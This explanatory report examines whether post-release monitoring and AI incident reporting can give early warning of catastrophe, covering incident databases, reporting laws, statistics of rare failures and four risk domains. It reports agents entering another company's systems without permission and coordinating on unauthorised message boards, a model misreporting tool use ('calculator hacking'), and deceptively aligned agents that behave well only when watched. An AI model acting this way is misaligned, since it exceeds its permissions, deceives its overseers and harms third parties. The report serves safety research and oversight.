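# Monitoring AI after release and reporting incidents as early warning of catastrophe

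## The monitoring tools and what an early warning requires

Post-market monitoring is the collection and review of evidence about a product's safety after its release. Drug companies and airlines have practised it for decades. It is newer for artificial intelligence, where it covers chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves using files, websites or machinery. One reason for it is that, before release, a company can test only for failures that someone has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what can emerge in real use, including deliberate attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that never appeared in the laboratory. A recital to the European Union's AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a related reason for making providers (the companies that supply AI systems)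 monitor them, which is to correct promptly the risks that emerge when systems go on learning after release.

Some supporters of monitoring want it to warn of a catastrophe before the first one happens, as well as count injuries and frauds. People still disagree about whether the existing tools can provide that warning or mainly count harms that rise with the number of users.

### Three tools

Public incident databases are the most visible of the tools. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a news story, court filing or other public document, and human editors decide whether it describes a specific event in which an AI system played a real part. The database held 6,173 such reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Several reports often cover the same event, so the number of incidents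 is much smaller. In October 2025 the database had about 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the contents as publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm, and the editors do not rule on whether they are true.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated version. It draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant items. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the yield as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, and acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of what happens. Anyone can read either database, but neither can include events that no journalist,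 court or member of the public has heard of.

Mandatory reporting laws oblige a company to inform an authority when something serious has gone wrong. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of a California law, sets out one such scheme. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public may also report incidents. Officials can pass the reports on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public gets an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies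 to report a "serious incident" within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Providers monitor usage themselves, and this reveals far more than the other monitoring tools. Automated filters screen what users type and what the model answers, slower and more thorough checks examine the exchanges that the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs look for patterns that both missed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its next steps on its *Threat Intelligence* page. Investigators work out what a suspicious user was doing and, where they can, who it was. They ban the accounts, use the findings to update the filters and, "when relevant", share them with governments, other investigators and the public.

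Outsiders see only totals and selected cases, because the raw data stays inside the company. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, and the January edition of the same page gives 1.45 million for the previous half-year. This nearly eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement. Anthropic can also ban an account for breaking its rules on which countries may use the service, which has little to do with danger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that the company chose them as the most notable and novel it had found.

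### From hazard to harm

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could have under slightly different conditions. An event can be both. For example, a model that breaks out of its test environment without damaging anything has crossed a limit and may also have come close to doing damage.

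In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) arrange such terms along a scale that begins before anything has happened. The table below adds catastrophe at the far end and uses one invented example throughout, an AI agent that controls the chlorine in a town's drinking water.

| Step | Meaning | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A flaw in the system, whether or not anything has set it off | The agent ignores its upper limit for chlorine whenever a sensor fails |
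| Situation | The flaw meets real conditions | A town hands its water plant over to the agent |
| Near miss | An event that could easily have caused serious harm | A sensor fails, the dose shoots up, and an operator who happens to be watching shuts a valve |
| Harm event | An event that does cause harm | Nobody is watching, and forty people fall ill |
| Catastrophe | Harm on a very large scale | The same sensor fails in hundreds of towns on one day |

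A precursor is an earlier, smaller event that shares a cause with a possible catastrophe. Precursors can occur at different steps on the scale. The near miss and the harm event in the table are both precursors, because the same flaw could poison hundreds of towns. If a chatbot tells a resident to put too much chlorine in a swimming pool, that is also an AI incident involving chlorine, but it is not a precursor of the catastrophe in the last row because it has a different cause.

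Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and calls anything that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". Its closest term for a precursor of catastrophe is "serious AI hazard", which techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* quotes as an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or an "AI disaster". The EU counts an event as a serious incident only if harm has occurred. The editors of the AI Incident Database also accept near harm. They count a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard worked. This rule is sensible for an archive of harm, but it discards information useful for early warning, since a safeguard that activates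 every week is strong evidence about the underlying hazard.

In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same proportions as medical ones. If they do, a system that collects only reports of harm misses most of the available evidence. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

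Every step on the scale can occur during internal use, which is the training, testing and running of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that OpenAI had suspended staff access to a model built to work for long periods, after monitoring of its internal use showed behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. In the same month, July 2026, OpenAI models under test got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model meant only for internal use.

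Post-market monitoring in the strict sense starts too late for such events, because they happen before the model is on the market. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the AI Act's definitions, excludes models in research and development before their market release from the term "general-purpose AI model". California's law, by contrast, requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

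### Two kinds of risk

Wrong advice from chatbots is an adoption-scaled risk, meaning that its expected harm grows roughly in proportion to how widely people use AI. If one conversation in a million ends in advice that seriously hurts someone, ten million conversations produce about ten such cases and a billion produce about a thousand, even though each conversation is no more dangerous than before. A single case can be terrible. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the British non-profit Centre for Long-Term Resilience, mentions a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his own life in 2023. But the cases start early and arrive one at a time, so the people who collect them have a chance to find the fault while the total is still small.

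A model that could guide one untrained person through making a weapon able to kill thousands poses a threshold-triggered risk, which is negligible until a system reaches some capability, after which one system or one user may cause great harm. Until the model reaches that capability, even many malicious users achieve nothing with it, and the count of harm events stays at zero. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" fits this pattern. It covers a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, and the routes it names include expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon. In September 2026 WDBO, an American radio station, reported a warning from Anthropic that lone individuals could now create threats that would not have been possible a year earlier.

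The number of users still matters in the second case, because once the threshold is passed, more users means a better chance that one of them wants to do it. But growth in use before the threshold produces no casualties from which to judge how close the threshold is, which is what makes monitoring difficult.

Lawmakers often handle the two kinds together. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" covers advanced models with a significant impact on the market because of their reach or their foreseeable harm to health, security or society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) discusses whether rules should apply above a certain amount of computing power or number of users. The number of users tracks adoption fairly well. Computing power is a rough measure of capability, but only a computing threshold could cover a dangerous model that hardly anyone uses.

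### What has to go right

An early warning requires a precursor to occur, someone to notice it, someone to understand what it implies, and someone to act within the lead time, which is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of.

Go back to the water plants. In March a sensor fails in one town, the agent pours in chlorine and an operator shuts the valve. In June the sensor's manufacturer will send out a faulty update that knocks out the same part in hundreds of towns overnight. Nobody knows this in March, but the lead time is three months, which is ample for correcting the agent. There are still four ways to lose it:

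- **No precursor.** The sensors all work perfectly until June, and the first failure anywhere is the mass failure.
- **Nobody notices.** The operator shuts the valve, finishes the shift and writes nothing down, or writes it in a logbook that never leaves the plant.
- **Nobody understands.** The report reaches the agent's supplier, where the support desk files it under broken sensors and posts a new one. The sensor was never the problem. The agent's disregard of its own limit was.
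- **Nobody acts in time.** An engineer at the supplier sees the point in late May, and the correction needs six weeks of testing and approval.

The outcome in June is the same each time. If each condition holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held, all of them hold only about two times in three.

Better reporting mostly helps people notice precursors. It can't help when no precursor occurs, and it doesn't guarantee that people will understand a precursor or act on it. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk, and Wei and Heim treat a report as the start of a longer process of investigation, correction and follow-up. Noticing is difficult even for companies with automated monitors. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.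 Reporting delays also shorten the lead time. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, examined 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. With that delay, the March event in the water case would be reported in August or September.

### Two answers to the question

People who expect monitoring to warn of catastrophe argue that large failures share causes with small ones, and that the small ones are far more common. Shaffer Shane lists early warning of larger harms among the main reasons for the British government to collect incident reports, and wants officials to learn of novel harms through a working process before they read about them in the news. California's legislators similarly stated in their findings that timely reports let the government respond if dangerous capabilities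 emerge in frontier models.

The argument also applies to threshold-triggered risks. Someone who tries to get a provider's model to help with a weapon leaves traces even if the attempt fails. According to WDBO, Anthropic's September report included blocked efforts at research that could have led to biological weapons. A provider can see such attempts even though they never appear in a count of casualties.

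The opposing view is that monitoring mainly measures how much AI is used. Its main premise comes from Abraham and colleagues, who nonetheless think experts can draw useful judgements from the data. They explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how often a given amount of use leads to harm, how much use there is, and how readily people report what they see. A rising count may therefore mean only that more people use AI. The count can rise even while the technology improves. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are spreading while becoming safer per mile.

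A count of zero incidents is not reassuring either. Abraham and colleagues call the stage before any recorded incident an "absence of evidence", which may reflect poor detection as easily as real safety. Providers can see only the use they monitor, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no trace in a company's logs. People persuaded by this would still keep the databases and reports for the harms they do measure, but look elsewhere for signs of catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour incident reporting, argue that policy should draw on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as on observed harms.

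Little dispute remains about whether monitoring can track bad advice from chatbots. Cases are frequent, so a count adjusted for use would show whether the problem is getting worse. People still disagree about whether a model about to pass a dangerous threshold would first produce small failures where someone is monitoring.

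## What incident counts can say about a catastrophe that has not happened

If people have used an AI system a million times and it has never caused a certain kind of disaster, that record limits how often the disaster can happen per use. But a rate within that limit could still mean many disasters for a product that people use billions of times.

### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the chance that a single use causes the event, and suppose that the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without an event is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance equals 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one event would have been more than 95%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call this approximation the rule of three.

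After a million uses without an event, the upper bound on the event rate is 3 in a million. A billion uses at that rate would produce about 3,000 events, and language models receive billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). The same record is also compatible with a rate of zero, because the bound is only the highest rate the data can't rule out.

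It would take three billion uses without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that the expected number of events in the next billion uses is below one. Even that is a weak guarantee if the event is a catastrophe, because an expected number of one still means a 63% chance of at least one.

All this assumes that somebody would have noticed an event if one had happened. Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem, because drug trials often end with no sign of a rare side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked as well as how many patients they studied. *Missing data as data* gives an example from crime surveys, in which finding no burglaries after hearing from 99% of a city's people is much better evidence that there were none than finding no burglaries after hearing from 10%.

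If only a share r of events gets reported, the chance that a given use leads to a report is rp, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(rn). With a reporting rate of 5%, a million uses without a report are consistent with a true rate as high as 60 events per million uses, or 60,000 per billion.

r is usually unknown. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators therefore tell companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. For a side effect first seen after a drug goes on sale, the guidance is to apply the rule of three to the patients in the earlier trials, even though this can make the effect look more common than it is. Public AI incident databases usually lack n as well as r, because figures on use are seldom public, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A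 Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

A company with its own logs knows n, but a realistic audit still gives a weaker bound than the rule of three. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not listed in advance. They assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. On those assumptions, the rarest behaviour they could count on finding occurs in 0.00286% of cases, or about 1 in 35,000, which is nearly seven times the bound from the rule of three. They found nothing new, but a behaviour they missed could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion conversations.

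### Will a report come before the catastrophe?

The rule of three treats every event alike, but early warning relies on the hope that mild events come first and that somebody reports them. A simple model with invented numbers shows when this hope is reasonable, though it doesn't estimate any real risk.

Suppose that events of some type happen from time to time, for example an AI agent ignoring a safety limit. Each event becomes a catastrophe with escalation probability c. If it doesn't, it ends as a near miss, and somebody able to act hears of it with probability r, the reporting rate. The chance that an event is a catastrophe is therefore c, and the chance that it is a reported near miss is (1 − c)r. Everything else is a near miss that nobody reports. Those change nothing, so they drop out, and the chance that a report comes before the first catastrophe is

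(1 − c)r / (c + (1 − c)r).

With c = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the chance of a warning is 0.0495 / 0.0595, or about 83%, even though the monitoring system misses 95% of near misses. With c = 0.5 and the same reporting rate, the chance falls to 0.025 / 0.525, or about 5%.

| Escalation probability | 5% of near misses reported | 50% reported | All reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
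| 1% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 50% |

The last column is 1 − c. No reporting law can do better than that, because some first events will be catastrophes. For small c, the odds that a report comes before a catastrophe are roughly r to c. A 5% reporting rate is therefore ample when one event in a thousand escalates but nearly useless when half do. If dangerous AI events escalated as rarely as the incidents in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, even a low reporting rate would help a good deal.

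The model assumes that one report is enough to prompt action, but organisations often wait for a pattern. If q is the chance that a report comes before a catastrophe, the chance of getting k reports first is q<sup>k</sup>, because after each report the chance that another comes before the catastrophe is again q. With q = 83%, the chance of five reports before the catastrophe is 40%, and the chance of ten, the number that Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would need, is 16%. If people reported every near miss, the chance of ten reports coming first would rise to about 90%, which is a better argument for thorough reporting than the table provides.

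The formula doesn't depend on the number of users. Doubling use doubles both the near misses and the chances of catastrophe, so the odds that a near miss comes first stay the same. But heavier use leaves less time, on average, between the warning and a catastrophe. If events arrive at rate L and a fraction c of them are catastrophes, then catastrophes arrive at rate Lc, and the chance of getting through a response time T without one is exp(−LcT).

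If there are 100 events a year and c = 0.01, we expect one catastrophe a year. If a fix takes three months, the chance of no catastrophe during that time is exp(−0.25), or 78%. Multiplying by the 83% chance of getting a report first gives a 65% chance that the warning comes and the fix arrives in time. If use grows tenfold, reports come about once a week instead of once every ten weeks, but the chance of no catastrophe during the three months drops to 8%, and the overall chance of success drops to 7%. The company would have to finish the fix in nine days to bring the chance of avoiding a catastrophe during the fix back to 78%.

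T also includes the time before anyone reads the report. In the original case of 100 events a year, adding the average delay of 170 days that Abraham and colleagues found for self-driving cars cuts the chance of avoiding a catastrophe during T from 78% to 49%. A company can shorten T by suspending the system on the day the report arrives and looking for the fault afterwards. With 1,000 events a year, the chance of getting through that day without a catastrophe is about 97%. So at a large scale, being able to stop a system at short notice may matter more than being able to repair it quickly.

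### Shared causes

Both calculations treat events as independent, and failures of AI models often aren't. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on school mathematics problems, each in about 100,000 variants that differed only in names and numbers. The errors clustered heavily. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. In the examples from the other two models, a single value accounted for 81% of the errors in one and 86% in the other.

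A record without incidents is weak evidence of safety if the trigger never appeared in it. For example, a million problems without the fraction 2/7 don't test the model on 2/7. Also, if 1,000 customers each make the same request 1,000 times and get the same result each time, the record has a million uses but only about 1,000 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 3 in a million to about 3 in a thousand. Zhao (2026) warns more generally in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

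Shared causes can also make a warning more valuable. If one fault causes most of the failures, understanding a single near miss may be enough to prevent them, which is why the first sensor failure in the water-plant example would have been so useful. But a shared cause can also set off many events at once, before anyone can learn from the first. Suppose a faulty update triggers 300 events in the same hour, and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The chance that none does is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The formula for reports is based on events coming one at a time, so it would be far too optimistic here.

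A program's failure rate also depends on who is using it. Zhao points out that two people running the same program can have very different chances of failure, because one often gives it inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. With language models, even small differences in wording matter. Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test, and found that the rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

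Zhao also cites an old study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years, on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of distinct faults is therefore a poor guide to how often a system fails. But at the scale of AI use, even rare faults can appear often. If one user would meet a fault once in 5,000 years, a million similar users would meet it about 200 times a year. That may be tolerable if the failure is merely annoying, but a fault that could be catastrophic deserves attention however rarely any one person would meet it.

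### An old record and a new model

The model also held c constant. Of the model's assumptions, this one matters most for threshold-triggered risks and is the least likely to hold after a better AI model is released.

If 10,000 people have asked a chatbot to help them build a weapon, and all of them failed because the chatbot lacked the necessary knowledge, then by the rule of three the chance of success per attempt was at most 3 in 10,000. If the company then releases a model that has this knowledge, the 10,000 failures are no evidence about the chance of success with the new model. The old model's lack of knowledge explains them completely, so they would have occurred whether attempts with the new model succeed one time in a million or one time in two.

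The chance of an early report can fall just as abruptly. If c jumps from 0.01 to 0.5, the chance drops from 83% to 5%, even though the reporting system has not changed. People who trusted the system because of its years of useful warnings would then be relying on one that was unlikely to produce an early report.

The old log of failed attempts is still useful as a measure of demand. The 10,000 attempts show how many people want a weapon, which helps a provider estimate the danger of a model that could give them one. With 10,000 attempts a year, a success rate of even 1 in 1,000 would mean ten successes. The provider needs separate tests of the new model to estimate that rate.

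It takes judgement to decide when a new model is too different for the old record to apply. Zhao argues that a change in the software, its settings or its surroundings can invalidate an earlier claim about reliability, and that anyone who applies old evidence to a new version must justify it. For ordinary misbehaviour, the old record can be a fairly good guide. Williams and colleagues found that rates in a typical category varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. But the change of model mattered more for the categories with the largest swings, which is a problem for early warning because those swings are what a warning system is meant to catch.

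### Heavy tails

This section has so far treated each event as either a catastrophe or a near miss, but harms vary in size. If a few events cause most of the damage, past averages can be badly misleading. Statisticians call the distribution of such harms heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large value shrinks slowly as the value grows.

Two invented distributions show the difference. In the first, severity is thin-tailed (exponential) with an average of 1. One event in a thousand exceeds a severity of about 7, and one in a million exceeds about 14. A record of a thousand events therefore gives a fair idea of how bad things can get, because a record a thousand times as long would only about double the worst case.

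In the second case, the chance that an event exceeds severity x is x<sup>−1.1</sup>, for x of 1 or more. The median event has a severity of about 2. One event in a thousand exceeds about 530, and one in a million exceeds about 285,000. The true average is 11, but the most severe 0.1% of events account for more than half of it, so the average of a thousand past events will usually be too low. As more events are added, that average will also look stable for long periods and then jump.

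The escalation probability depends heavily on the shape of the tail. If a catastrophe means a severity above 1,000, the thin-tailed distribution almost never produces one, while the heavy-tailed distribution produces one about once in 2,000 events. To find out which kind of distribution AI harms follow, researchers would need records of some very large events, which they don't have before a first catastrophe. They can argue from other industries or from the mechanism of a particular harm, but an average over minor incidents can't settle the question.

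### Forecasting from small tests

Developers want to learn about one-in-a-million failures before customers encounter them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning about such failures from tests in which nothing goes wrong.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, call a query's probability of producing the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries that the model refused in testing may have very different elicitation probabilities.

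The method estimates the elicitation probability p of each test query and converts it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It keeps the ten highest scores and plots them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. The forecaster fits a line and extends it to queries rarer than any in the test.

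Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query in every hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in the whole thousand has 1 in 10,000. A straight line on the paper's scale means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries, here by a third, from 6 to 4. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The developer therefore has good reason to expect some failures after release, even though it saw none in testing.

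Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on AI-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The forecasts of the riskiest query still had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This is probably the best argument for the method, since underestimates are the dangerous kind of error.

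The method forecasts what happens when the same model receives many more queries of the same kind. It assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The authors never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. They suggest that the line could be extended to billions of queries, but they didn't check it at that distance. The model must also already be capable of the behaviour, however rarely it occurs. If a model doesn't know how to design a weapon, its scores measure how often it produces text that looks like a weapon design, and extending the line can't predict when a later model will produce a design that works. A developer can rerun the tests on the later model before releasing it, which would help as long as the test queries resemble what people will ask that model. They may not if the model can do things that nobody thought of asking for before.

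Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, less than a tenfold increase, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

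Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two causes. The tail may be heavier than the straight line assumes, or the real traffic may contain a rare and risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Drawing a better line can't fix the second problem if common prompts carry little information about the rare ones. They therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures fall where the forecast puts them. In two artificial settings this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60, but the improvement on the toxic prompts was much smaller. An offensive word is a minor harm, so their result doesn't show that forecasts of dangerous behaviour would fail in the same way, but it is a reason to be cautious about the accuracy that Jones and colleagues got on machine-written queries.

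Other researchers have worked on measuring rare failures instead of extrapolating to them. Kim and colleagues calculate that random testing would take about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value. Their method needs up to 156 times fewer runs. It learns which inputs tend to cause failures, tests those more often and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Angell and colleagues apply the same principle to a model's answers. They sample from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

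Their results also show that a short test can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When one model answered each of 313 harmful requests once, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into stages. The method finds, for example, the worst tenth of a model's responses, then searches near the prompts that caused them for the worst tenth of those, and so on. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, though no stage involves anything rarer than 1 in 10. The researchers used this to find prompts that make models produce enormously long or repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 trials. Their prompts come from an artificial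 distribution, and they state that the probabilities aren't estimates of what happens in real use. The method also requires a severe behaviour to have milder versions that the search can find first, as a very long answer has slightly shorter ones.

Williams and colleagues stay closest to real use. They take past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. The share of bad answers is their forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about which tools the model had used, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. They were more accurate than one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses deliberately difficult prompts. They were not clearly more accurate than assuming the new model would behave like the old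 one, except where behaviour changed a lot. For GPT-5.4, the rate changed by half or more in 11 categories, and the forecast was closer than that assumption in eight of them.

The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The paper attributes the error mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers could reduce. Calculator hacking was also the method's best success, because the paper found in retrospect that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before the release of GPT-5.1, the earlier model in which it first appeared.

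Williams and colleagues are much less hopeful about catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Testing risky conversations more heavily could raise that chance. But they concede that this wouldn't be enough if a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't and nothing in the old conversations prompts it to.

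## Which dangers would show smaller events first

Whether small events come before a large one depends on the danger. People who worry about an AI catastrophe often discuss four: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI agents, and AI that speeds up its own development.

A small event need not be harmful. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write out their argument that a system poses no threat to national security before they release it. They would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't help an amateur find and exploit flaws in realistic software. If an amateur does so with the model's help on a practice machine, the developer would have to file a report, even though nobody was harmed. The rule only covers dangers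 that the developer's claims address.

### Biological misuse

The first sign of an AI-assisted biological weapon would probably be a conversation in which somebody asks a model for help. The blocked efforts in Anthropic's September report are examples. Later signs would be physical, such as a suspicious order to a laboratory supplier or an unexplained illness. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues for putting the main defences at this later stage, by screening what people can buy. Buying supplies and growing organisms takes time, so such an attack should leave more time to respond than a purely software-based one, if somebody notices the signs.

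Would-be attackers know the most about their own near misses and have strong reasons to hide them. An attacker whose pathogen culture dies won't report it, so almost nothing gets reported except conversations and purchases. Conversations are also hard to interpret, because a student and a would-be attacker may type the same question. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

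Misuse by the public can appear only after release, although the ability that makes it dangerous may show up earlier in a company's tests. The first harm could be almost any size. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet laboratory and killed 68 people within six weeks, while Ortega cites an estimate that an escaped pandemic pathogen could kill tens of millions. Neither figure involves AI. A pandemic pathogen spreads from person to person, which anthrax doesn't normally do, so the size of the first event would depend heavily on what the attacker chose, and an attacker could start with the more dangerous pathogen.

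Narayanan and Kapoor consider bioweapons a real risk but not an AI risk, because information about them is already online and the existing defences work against attackers with or without AI. If they are right, biosecurity officials already look for the relevant precursors, and AI incident reports would add little. But if models give people skills that a web search doesn't, the same defences will have to stop many more people capable of an attack.

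### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks offer many more chances of a warning. Attackers try many targets, some better defended than others, and many attempts fail or do limited damage. Victims also keep their own logs, so they can detect an attack without the AI company's help. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recalls that Hugging Face contained the July intrusion into its systems, while OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

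Precursors can therefore appear after release or, as in that case, while a company is still testing. Recognising them as AI incidents is harder, because a victim sees what an intruder did but usually can't tell whether a person or a model planned it. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI. A growing danger from AI could go unnoticed for some time among ordinary computer crimes.

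The first visible event would probably be small, such as the theft of one account or one company's files. But many organisations run the same software, and a single flaw can expose all of them at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Ortega cites warnings that an attack on an electricity grid could cut the power within hours. So monitoring is likely to show that attacks in general are becoming more dangerous, but it may give no warning of the most damaging one.

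### Loss of control over AI agents

A precursor here would be an agent that gets round a restriction, misreports its work or enters a system without permission. Such events will often happen first during internal use. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before hundreds of agents used one to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face.

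The size of the first visible event would depend on why agents misbehave. A careless agent breaks rules whenever the chance arises, even when it has little access and can do little damage, so its owners should see many minor failures. Researchers call an agent deceptively aligned if it behaves well only while it is likely to be caught. Such an agent's owners would have nothing to report until it had enough access to succeed, and its first visible failure could be very large. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

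Even a careless agent could do great damage the first time it failed if a company had put it in charge of too much. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes an enormous loss of data. They treat this as a reason to avoid such concentrations of power.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The early sign of this danger is that models do a growing share of the research, and each new model arrives sooner, or improves more on the last, than the trend would suggest. This happens during internal use and harms nobody, so a rule that only covers harmful incidents would never require a company to report it. A company could still publish measurements, such as how much of its research the models do and how much that speeds up the work.

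AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasts that AI will begin to improve itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. The group expects AI companies to adopt their own models quickly because the companies are skilled users and face little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI research already relies heavily on AI and expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment but expects the change to be steep, like the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one beside it. So both sides expect precursors but disagree about how much time those would leave to respond.

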